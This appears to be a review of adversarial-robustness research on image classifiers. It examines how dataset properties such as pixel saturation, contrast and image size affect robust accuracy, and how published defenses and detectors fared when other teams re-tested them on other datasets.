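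Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class tasks built from real images and tested them on classes that had not appeared in training. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%. That is only 2.8 points better than a classifier that always gives the same answer, which scores 50% under any attack when the two classes are equally common.

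## Experiments that change only the data

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks reached a robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the attacks on CIFAR-10 had a much smaller perturbation budget. By contrast, the best clean accuracies on the two datasets were less than 3 points apart, according to Ding and colleagues. To find out how much of the gap in robust accuracy comes from the images, several groups have since kept the training method fixed and changed only the dataset.

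### The gap today

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by nearly 30 points since 2017, at great expense. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% by training a network on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. They tested the network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They expect robust accuracy to level off near 90%, extrapolating from networks and datasets of different sizes.

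In a small study by the same group, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. The attack had changed the remaining images so much that their original labels no longer fit, so the realistic ceiling on this test is about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations of training to match people, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used.

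Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports the most robust entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers that also uses AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All three entries date from 2024, and the leaderboard has nothing newer. The ImageNet-1K figure looks good beside the one for CIFAR-100, but the attacker had only half the budget on ImageNet-1K. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four strong ImageNet classifiers with human viewers. At the same budget as the ImageNet-1K entry, 4/255, their robust accuracies on a sample of 1,000 images ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

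### Rounding the pixels of MNIST

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a simple reason for the good results on MNIST. In an average image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can move only that 6% across the midpoint of 0.5. If the network first rounds every pixel to black or white, the attack can therefore change at most about 47 of the rounded image's 784 pixels.

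They added this rounding step to an ordinary convolutional network trained without adversarial examples. Under an iterative gradient attack, its error was at most 11.4%, close to the 10.7% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The true error may be higher, since rounding flattens the gradients that such an attack follows. But the limit of 47 pixels holds for any attack within the budget.

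On MNIST, a trivial preprocessing step does about as well as a defense that requires heavy computation. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no similarly simple step for ImageNet. MNIST has other peculiarities that can make a defense look better than it is. For example, some attack detectors relied on the blank borders of its images.

Small changes to the images also reduced the robustness. Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20 degrees before attacking it. Both the rounding network and the adversarially trained one still misclassified fewer than 5% of the rotated digits without an attack, but under attack the accuracy of both fell to 65%. It fell below 50% when the researchers also flipped five random pixels per image. Rotating a digit usually creates gray pixels along its edges, which may explain part of the drop, but the researchers did not test this.

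Schmidt and colleagues built a similar step into the network itself, to check what their Bernoulli model had suggested about nearly binary images. They replaced the first convolutional layer with two fixed filters,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\epsilon) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-(1-\epsilon)),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. If an attacker brightens a black pixel by up to $\epsilon$, both filters still give zero, so the change never reaches the rest of the network. White pixels can still vary, but most of an MNIST image is black background.

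With these filters, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust on MNIST. At a budget of 0.1, it came close to the best published results even without adversarial training. The gain can't have come from a more powerful network, because fixing the filters only restricts a first layer that could have learned them anyway. On CIFAR-10, the filters made no significant difference.

### Grayer digits and starker photographs

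MNIST shows digits and CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, often against a cluttered background, so the datasets differ in much more than their pixel values. Ding and colleagues removed this difference in content by making several versions of each dataset in which the pictures still show the same things. They trained a new network on each version and tested it on that same version, so their experiments test whether the method works again, not whether an already trained network works on unfamiliar images.

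They made MNIST less binary by smoothing it. A filter replaces each pixel with the average of a small square around it, and the new image keeps whichever is brighter, the original pixel or the average. The strokes stay white but gain a gray halo, which widens as the square grows. Ding and colleagues also made a binarized version by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. All versions used the same small convolutional network and a budget of 0.3:

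| Version of MNIST | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, 2 × 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Smoothed, 3 × 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| Smoothed, 4 × 4 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 90.3% |
| Smoothed, 5 × 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
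| Smoothed, 6 × 6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 87.6% |
| Smoothed, 7 × 7 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Smoothed, 8 × 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, while robust accuracy falls by 15 points from the top of the table to the bottom. (The original digits score higher here than the 89.3% of Mądry and colleagues, probably because that figure comes from the strongest of several attacks.)

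For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues went in the other direction and pushed pixel values away from middle gray. They replaced each value $x$ with

$$\hat{x}^{(p)} = \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac12$$

At a saturation level of $p = 2$, the formula leaves the image as it was. Lower levels pull values toward 0.5, higher levels push them toward 0 and 1, and an infinite level rounds them. A value of 0.55, for example, becomes 0.66 at level 4 and 0.875 at level 16. All versions used the same wide ResNet and a budget of 8/255:

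| Saturation level of CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 1.5 | 94.7% | 83.7% | 38.7% |
| 1.75 | 95.2% | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 2.25 | 94.8% | 85.4% | 44.4% |
| 2.5 | 94.8% | 84.8% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
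| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 79.9% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original data and level 16, clean accuracy after ordinary training falls by only 2 points, but robust accuracy rises by 36. Adversarial training would seem partly successful if tested on the original data, but on level 16 attacks would seem hardly to matter. The pictures show the same objects, and the network, training method and budget are the same, so changing the data alone can change the conclusion about a defense.

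Above level 16, the comparison is harder to interpret, because the accuracy of ordinary training also starts to fall as the pictures lose detail. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy at the intermediate levels. At level 8, the adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of 80.4%, 13 points below the ordinary one. Ordinary training reaches almost exactly the same accuracy on fully rounded pictures, so the adversarially trained network may be using little more than whether each value is above or below the midpoint.

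These results don't mean that saturating photographs is a good defense, because the attacker in this experiment changes the picture after it has been saturated. An attacker who could change the original photograph would benefit, since saturation at level 16 turns a shift of 8/255 in a middle gray value into one of about 0.35.

Ding and colleagues measured robust accuracy only with PGD, so a better attack might lower some of the figures. For MNIST, they also have evidence that doesn't depend on any attack. They trained a small convolutional network with a method that provides certificates for many images. On binarized MNIST, the network had a clean accuracy of 97.65% and a certified error of 3.00%, which means no attack within the budget can raise its error above 3.00%. The same method gave a certified error of 37.70% on ordinary MNIST and an even higher one on CIFAR-10.

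Certified error differs greatly between the two versions of MNIST, though a viewer would barely notice the change in the images. But certified error is an upper limit on the error that attacks can cause. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network in the first table misclassified only 4.9% of the ordinary digits, so gray pixels may make robustness harder to prove as well as harder to achieve.

### Lighting and edges

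Real collections of photographs differ in brightness, although none are saturated to level 16. Ding and colleagues imitated these differences with gamma correction, a common way to adjust exposure, which raises each pixel value to a power $\gamma$. Increasing $\gamma$ darkens a picture, with $\gamma = 1$ leaving it unchanged. They retrained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with $\gamma$ between 0.6 and 1.4. Clean accuracy was almost the same for every version after ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely after adversarial training.

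For the retailer, this is a more realistic warning than the saturation test, because customers take photographs with different cameras and in different light, and the camera or the retailer's software may adjust the exposure afterwards. A developer could test adversarial training on well-lit catalog photographs and get a noticeably different result from the same method on customers' snapshots of the same products. The difference would not show up in clean accuracy.

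A harder dataset isn't necessarily a better test either. Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST, which reduces each piece of clothing to a line drawing, and then trained on both versions with the settings they had used for MNIST:

| | Fashion-MNIST | Edge version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 81.2% | 87.2% |
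| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 65.3% | 86.6% |

The line drawings contain less information, so they are harder to classify, but their binary pixels make them much easier to defend. Both versions are harder than MNIST in terms of clean accuracy, but only the original Fashion-MNIST resembles CIFAR-10 in how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy and how far accuracy falls under attack. Ding and colleagues conclude that a new test dataset should be "harder in the right way".

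This result partly supports using Fashion-MNIST, because its gray shades make it a better test than MNIST for defenses that succeed by rounding pixel values. But the experiment did not vary the other features that distinguish Fashion-MNIST from photographs.

### Different tasks and image sizes

The gap between digits and photographs might still depend on the network. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, compared MNIST and CIFAR-10 on three architectures: LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet50, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer. They enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels with three color channels so that both datasets fit the same networks. They trained 20 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, and gave each MNIST network the same random starting parameters as its CIFAR-10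 counterpart.

None of these networks had a defense. Kunhardt and colleagues attacked them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-sized step along the gradient, and recorded the accuracy $f(\epsilon)$ at budgets from 0 to 0.3. Since the CIFAR-10 networks started from a lower clean accuracy, the researchers divided by it:

$$R = \frac{1}{0.3\, f(0)} \int_0^{0.3} f(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

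A network that the attack never harms has $R = 1$. On all three architectures, the MNIST networks scored higher than the CIFAR-10 networks, except that ResNet50 showed no difference after one pass through the training data.

Kunhardt and colleagues then averaged each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, pixel by pixel, to separate the effect of the task from that of the images. They trained some networks to name the digit in these blended pictures and others to name the object. After the first pass through the data, the networks that named digits were more robust than those that named objects on all three architectures. Robustness therefore also depends on what the network has to recognize, even when the pixels have similar statistics.

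The digit networks were also less robust on blended pictures than on plain MNIST, which Kunhardt and colleagues attribute to the more complex images. But averaging two pictures also halves the contrast of each, and a perturbation of a fixed size does more damage at low contrast. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested contrast separately. A network retrained on MNIST at half contrast had a clean accuracy of 97.97%, compared with 98.34% at normal contrast. Under FGSM at 16/255, the gap grew to 33 points. Contrast could explain some of the lost robustness on the blended pictures, but not the difference between naming digits and naming objects.

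Pan and Zufelt also varied image size. They shrank MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images to 14 by 14 pixels, enlarged them to 56 by 56, and trained a network of the same design at each size. Without a defense, the networks trained on the smallest images were the most robust in all but one case. Enlarging an image by copying its pixels made no difference in the Gaussian model, so the effect may come from how convolutional networks handle larger images. Pan and Zufelt instead suggest overfitting and the attacker's wider choice of changes as causes.

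Adding a defense often reversed the order. The defenses were JPEG compression and total variance minimization (TVM), both of which smooth away small changes before the image reaches the network. At small attack budgets, the larger images were usually more robust, because smoothing destroyed too much detail in the smaller ones. On 14 by 14 digits, TVM did more harm than the attacks at budgets up to 8/255. At 16/255, the order often changed again, and the smallest images were much more robust than the largest under several combinations of attack and defense.

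On ImageNet, the best image size depended on the defense. With TVM, accuracy was highest on images of 224 by 224 pixels at every budget, but with JPEG compression, accuracy on images of that size was very low at budgets of 8/255 and above. A developer who tested JPEG compression only on small images could overestimate or underestimate its accuracy on large ones.

These two studies are weaker evidence about defenses than Ding and colleagues' experiments. Kunhardt and colleagues used only a weak attack and no defense. Pan and Zufelt left out adversarial training, and none of their four attacks was designed to get around the smoothing. Together, the two studies are evidence that image size and contrast can matter, but weaker evidence of how much they would matter for a strong defense.

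### Which property of the data matters?

Saturation moves pixel values toward 0 and 1, leaves the attacker less room to change them, and increases the distances between images. Ding and colleagues tried to find out which of these effects explained the rise in robustness, and whether a larger network or more data could make up for the difference.

Ding and colleagues first considered whether robust accuracy is higher on saturated pictures because the attacker has fewer permitted changes. A pixel at 0 can only get brighter and a pixel at 1 can only get darker, so the volume of permitted changes shrinks by a factor of nearly $2^{3000}$ between the original CIFAR-10 and the fully saturated version. To test this explanation, they let PGD push pixels below 0 and above 1, which gave the attacker the same range of changes on every version. Robust accuracy fell only from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original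 photographs and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the fully saturated ones, so they rejected the explanation.

Distance between classes looked more promising, because it rose and fell with robust accuracy across the versions. Ding and colleagues measured it as the typical L2 distance from an image to its nearest neighbors in other classes. They then reduced the contrast of the original and the binarized digits until these distances matched those of the smoothed digits. If distance were the whole explanation, the robust accuracies in each row would be about equal:

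| Distance between classes | Smoothed MNIST | Original MNIST, lower contrast | Binarized MNIST, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

They are not, so this measure of distance can't fully explain the differences. Rounding probably explains the high figures in the last column. In the bottom row, black pixels have moved to 0.105 and white ones to 0.895. Both are still 0.395 from the midpoint, farther than an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move them, so a network that rounds its input loses no accuracy to the attack.

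This explanation works for digits but is hard to extend to natural photographs, because lighting, contrast, texture and background tend to vary together in real collections. The experiments can show that a dataset's pixel values affect robustness, but the retailer can't learn from them which measurable property of the customers' photographs would predict how well a defense will work.

Using a larger network did not remove the differences. On the smoothed digits, robust accuracy on test images stopped improving reliably beyond a certain network size. On the original CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues made the ResNet four times as wide, and its robust accuracy rose from 50.4% to 90.3% on the training images but fell from 45.5% to 43.2% on the test images.

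They also trained on subsets of 1,000 to 27,000 images and on the full training sets. On the MNIST versions, robust accuracy leveled off at around 27,000 images, so more data probably wouldn't make the smoothed digits as robust as the binarized ones. On the CIFAR-10 versions, robust accuracy was still rising at the full training set size.

Schmidt and colleagues ran a similar test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. They drew nested subsets with equal numbers of images from each class, trained networks on them against attackers with several budgets, and kept the best result for each subset size. On all three datasets, networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without one. On SVHN, which was large enough for both accuracies to level off, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy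 did.

Bartoldson and colleagues later used 300 million synthetic images, which fits this pattern, although larger networks and better training also contributed to their 74%. The amount of data needed depends on more than pixel values. Ding and colleagues found that additional training images affected robustness differently on binarized MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10, even though every value in both datasets is 0 or 1.

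## Published defenses tested again on other datasets

Ding and colleagues changed the data used in adversarial training, a defense that has held up on the datasets where its inventors tested it. Many other published defenses have failed on their inventors' own datasets, so a bad result on a new dataset is harder to interpret. If a defense does well on MNIST in its inventors' paper and badly on CIFAR-10 in someone else's, it may have protected the MNIST network and failed to transfer. Or it may never have worked, and the inventors' attack was too weak to find adversarial examples that a better attack would have found on MNIST too.

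The retailer might still want to adapt a defense that works on images of digits, but not one that never worked. Researchers re-testing a defense can distinguish these cases only if they also run a strong attack on the original dataset. Several teams did this between 2017 and 2020.

### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. Most of the detectors are designed to recognize and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. They used a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, so the architecture usually changed along with the data.

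Carlini and Wagner used an attack of their own that has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that makes the network answer with a chosen wrong class $t$, by minimizing

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $Z$ is the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. The second term falls as the logit for class $t$ rises relative to the others, $\kappa$ sets how far it should exceed them, and $c$ balances the two terms. The result is the distance between the original and altered images, and a better defense makes this distance larger. On undefended networks, the average distance was 2.05 for MNIST and 0.17 for CIFAR-10.

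They first attacked as someone unaware of the detector would, and then, where that failed, as someone who knew the detector and its parameters. The table covers eight of the ten:

| What the detector examines | Unaware attacker, MNIST | Unaware attacker, CIFAR-10 | Extra change an aware attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with an added "adversarial" class | 98.5% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms | 10% on MNIST, under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
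| Pixels, with a separate network | 98% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms | about 10% on MNIST, under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
| Inner layers, with a separate network | no claim by inventors | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | 34% on CIFAR-10 |
| Principal components of the image | caught | no detectable difference | evaded; no figure |
| Principal components of inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false alarms | 56% caught, 40% false alarms | unaware attack sufficed |
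| Statistics of whole sets of images | not caught | not caught | unaware attack sufficed |
| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | caught | not caught | 86% on MNIST |
| Variation under dropout | 75% caught | 95% caught | 80% on MNIST, about 400% on CIFAR-10 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector of adversarial images is the clearest case of a defense that depended on one dataset. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a weighted combination of components, ordered from those along which the training images vary most to those along which they vary least. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial examples have unusual weights on the last components, and Carlini and Wagner saw the same on MNIST.

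Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 of MNIST's 784 principal components consist mainly of border pixels, which are almost always zero because the digits sit in the middle of a larger frame. These components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. An ordinary attack changes the border slightly along with everything else, and the detector picks up that change. CIFAR-10's photographs have no blank border, and on that dataset they found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid it by changing only the earlier components.

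Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector uses the values $F^{n-1}(x)$ in the network's last hidden layer. If the network assigns an image $x$ to class $t$, the detector measures how close these values are to those of the training images $X_t$ in that class:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert F^{n-1}(x)-F^{n-1}(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The detector rejects images with low scores, since a low score means the image is unlike the known members of its supposed class. The detector worked on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial example, and the adversarial image scored higher 80% of the time. A threshold strict enough to reject most attacks would probably reject even more of the original images.

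The detector did partly work on MNIST. Even an attacker optimizing against it had to change the digits by 3.81 on average, enough for people to start noticing. Carlini and Wagner think it helped there because it is in effect a nearest-neighbor classifier on the network's features, and earlier researchers had found a very similar method effective on MNIST. They used the same strong attack on both datasets, so this is good evidence that the defense worked on MNIST but did not transfer.

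The first two detectors in the table learn from examples. Grosse and colleagues retrain the classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial images, and Gong and colleagues train a second network to tell natural and adversarial images apart. Neither group claimed that its detector works on CIFAR-10, where false alarms make both useless. Such a detector would flag 400 out of 1,000 natural images as adversarial and still miss three in ten attacks. Carlini and Wagner argue that detectors working directly on pixel values are too simple, and that this is especially visible on CIFAR-10.

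These two detectors' strong MNIST results also depend on the attacker not knowing about them. Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and detector as a single network with eleven classes, and their attack on it succeeded every time with only slightly larger changes to the images. Both explanations of a failed re-test can therefore be true of the same defense, since these detectors worked on MNIST but failed to transfer when the attacker was unaware of them, and never worked on either dataset when the attacker knew about them.

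Other defenses failed without a change of dataset. Metzen and colleagues tested the detector in the third row on CIFAR-10, where it caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack on the same dataset, it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of natural images. Li and Li also proposed blurring every image before classifying it, which undid 80% of the attacks made without knowledge of the defense. But blurring is equivalent to adding one more convolutional layer, and an attacker who accounts for that layer when computing the attack needs no larger changes to the image than before.

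### Two cases that run the other way

Results were not always worse on the harder dataset. Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. It runs the network on the same image $L$ times with dropout on and measures how much the outputs $F_r(x)$ vary:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert^2 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\rVert^2$$

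If the network gives the same output every time, $U$ is zero. A natural image should keep its label whichever units are off, while an adversarial one may not. The defense caught 75% of attacks made without knowledge of it on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, so a test on MNIST alone would have underrated it.

The detector was also the hardest of the ten to break. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Their second attack looked for images that fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and 98% of these got past the detector. It required changes 1.8 times as large as usual on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10, so the defense made the attack harder on CIFAR-10 by this measure too. But the change on CIFAR-10 was still only 1.1, which nobody would see, while the 3.68 needed on MNIST was close to visible, so the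 detector protects MNIST better if the standard is whether a person would notice the change.

The second defense, by Li and Li, applied PCA to the network's inner layers and used a chain of detectors that accepts an image only if every detector does. In their own test on ImageNet, the first detector caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner tested the defense on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first detector did far worse, and the whole chain rejected 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

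Carlini and Wagner changed both the attack and the dataset, so their result doesn't show that success on a large dataset fails to carry over to small ones. Li and Li had used an older attack on ImageNet, and Carlini and Wagner did not repeat that test with their own. They only cited earlier findings that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack. The detector may have been equally weak on ImageNet all along.

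One of the ten defenses failed when only the network changed. Bhagoji and colleagues reduced each MNIST digit to its first few principal components before classifying it. With 25 components, their fully connected network was nearly three times as hard to attack as the same network with all 784. A convolutional network with no defense was even harder to attack, and giving a convolutional network the reduced images did not make it harder to attack.

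Carlini and Wagner found that defenses originally tested only on MNIST typically did badly on CIFAR-10. Some could not produce an accurate classifier, some failed to detect even the simplest attack, and the others were weaker than the defenses originally tested on CIFAR-10.

### How often the first attack was too weak

Re-tests on the original datasets show how often a defense seemed robust because it was first tested against weak attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. They attacked each one on a dataset where its inventors had claimed robustness, and stayed within the inventors' perturbation budget. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and of those seven, six failed completely and one failed partly.

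Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10, or 80% with adversarial training. Gradients cannot pass through the encoding, so Athalye and colleagues computed them using a smooth approximation of it. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

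Testing on a large dataset did not prevent this mistake. Two of the seven defenses were tested on ImageNet. One of them resizes and pads every image at random, and its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over many random resizings. They could not reduce the published accuracy of two other defenses, one of which was adversarial training.

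Researchers proposing defenses then began to include adaptive attacks in their papers, but these were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen newer defenses, nearly all of which had faced some adaptive attack in their original papers. They reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. They needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked against all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need tuning for each defense.

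### Logit pairing, from MNIST to ImageNet

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tested whether adversarial training, which had worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, would also work on ImageNet. They trained an Inception network (a deep convolutional design) for about six days on a cluster with 53 workers. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, adversarial training alone reached a robust accuracy of only 3.9%.

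Their own addition, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), raised this to 27.9%. On top of adversarial training, ALP penalizes differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy. For a batch of $m$ images $x^{(i)}$ with attacked copies $\tilde x^{(i)}$, training minimizes

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\lVert f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde x^{(i)})\right\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the usual training loss, $f$ gives the logits, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. ALP also helped a little on the smaller datasets, raising robust accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on the house numbers in SVHN. With gains on three datasets and three architectures, the largest of them on ImageNet, this looked like a defense that transfers.

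But Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10 attack steps on ImageNet. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye downloaded the ImageNet model released with Kannan and colleagues' paper and ran up to 1,000 steps at the same perturbation budget. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the attacks produced the wrong class the attacker had chosen. Adversarial logit pairing had made the loss around each image bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to succeed.

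Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The released model was a ResNet. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) report in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that its training loss used only clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend a mixture of clean and attacked images. The 0.6% result is therefore stronger evidence against the released model than against the method.

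Mosbach and colleagues tested the method itself, along with two cheaper relatives that Kannan and colleagues had also proposed. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly chosen images, and logit squeezing simply penalizes large logits. Mosbach and colleagues trained these defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and attacked them first with PGD's default settings and then much harder, with up to 10,000 random starting points per image on MNIST and 100 on the other two. In each cell, the first figure is robust accuracy under the default attack and the second is robust accuracy under the strongest one:

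| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, classification loss on clean images only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial training, half the images attacked | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
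| The same with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Adversarial training, all images attacked | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| The same with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

A weak attack can make a defense that never worked look like one that failed to transfer. Under the default attack, logit squeezing scores 70.6%, 27.0% and 12.8%, and someone who saw only these figures would think it works on digits but not on photographs. Under the strongest attack, it scores 5% or less on every dataset, including digits.

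ALP on clean images did better than adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but worse on Tiny ImageNet. On MNIST, it kept 88.9% accuracy under an attack with 10,000 restarts, slightly more than adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, it was no better than logit squeezing and worse than full adversarial training, which kept 16.3%.

This is probably a real failure to transfer, though not one caused by the data alone. Mosbach and colleagues used a small LeNet on MNIST and ResNets of different depths on the other datasets, and the budget was 0.3 on MNIST but 16/255 elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, they also generated the training attacks differently, aiming each at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They also caution that ALP's remaining advantage may come from making adversarial examples harder to find instead of removing them.

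Adding ALP to half-strength adversarial training helped on all three datasets, by 1.7, 3.2 and 4.1 points. With only 1,000 test images per dataset, chance could explain some of these small gains.

A poor implementation on a new dataset can make a defense seem not to transfer when it does. Kannan and colleagues reported a misleadingly low 3.9% for adversarial training on ImageNet. They had trained against targeted attacks, which Engstrom and colleagues suspected was a poor substitute for the original method, and Mosbach and colleagues confirmed on Tiny ImageNet that training against untargeted attacks works better. The leading ImageNet-1K entry on RobustBench has since reached 62.1%, although against attacks with a quarter of the perturbation budget.

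### Nine defenses on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

A fairer way to study transfer is to build many defenses the same way on two datasets and test them all against the same attacker. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood et al., 2020) did this for nine defenses on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Seven already had CIFAR-10 versions, and the inventors of the other two had used ImageNet. Many had never been run on Fashion-MNIST.

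The attacker in this study cannot see the defended network's parameters, but has its training images and can ask it to label any image. The attacker trains a substitute network on those labels, attacks the substitute, and submits the resulting images to the defended network. Mahmood and colleagues report how much each defense increases the share of attacked images on which the attacker fails. This increase is $A = D - V$, where $D$ is the share with the defense and $V$ is the share without it. An image that the defense rejects counts as a failure for the attacker.

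The table gives the gains in percentage points against an iterative gradient attack with momentum, which did the most damage to undefended networks. Those networks withstood it on 25.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 11.1% of Fashion-MNIST images. The last column gives the change in clean accuracy, first on CIFAR-10 and then on Fashion-MNIST.

| Defense | How it works | Gain, CIFAR-10 | Gain, Fashion-MNIST | Change in clean accuracy |
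|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Zones (8 networks) | networks see different secret transformations and must all agree | 66.7 | 80.9 | −17.1 / −15.8 |
| The Odds are Odd | rejects images whose logits shift unusually under noise | 31.9 | 2.4 | −21.4 / −18.1 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms (4 transformations) | alters the image in random ways | 18.4 | 27.3 | −17.7 / −10.6 |
| Feature Distillation | modified JPEG compression | 13.8 | −4.3 | −21.5 / −8.2 |
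| ComDefend | compresses and reconstructs the image with a network | 8.4 | 7.4 | −4.3 / −0.5 |
| Distribution Classifier | classifies the spread of outputs over random resizings | −1.0 | −1.1 | −9.6 / −0.9 |
| Error Correcting Codes | networks predict parts of a code for each class | −3.0 | 7.4 | −3.7 / −1.4 |
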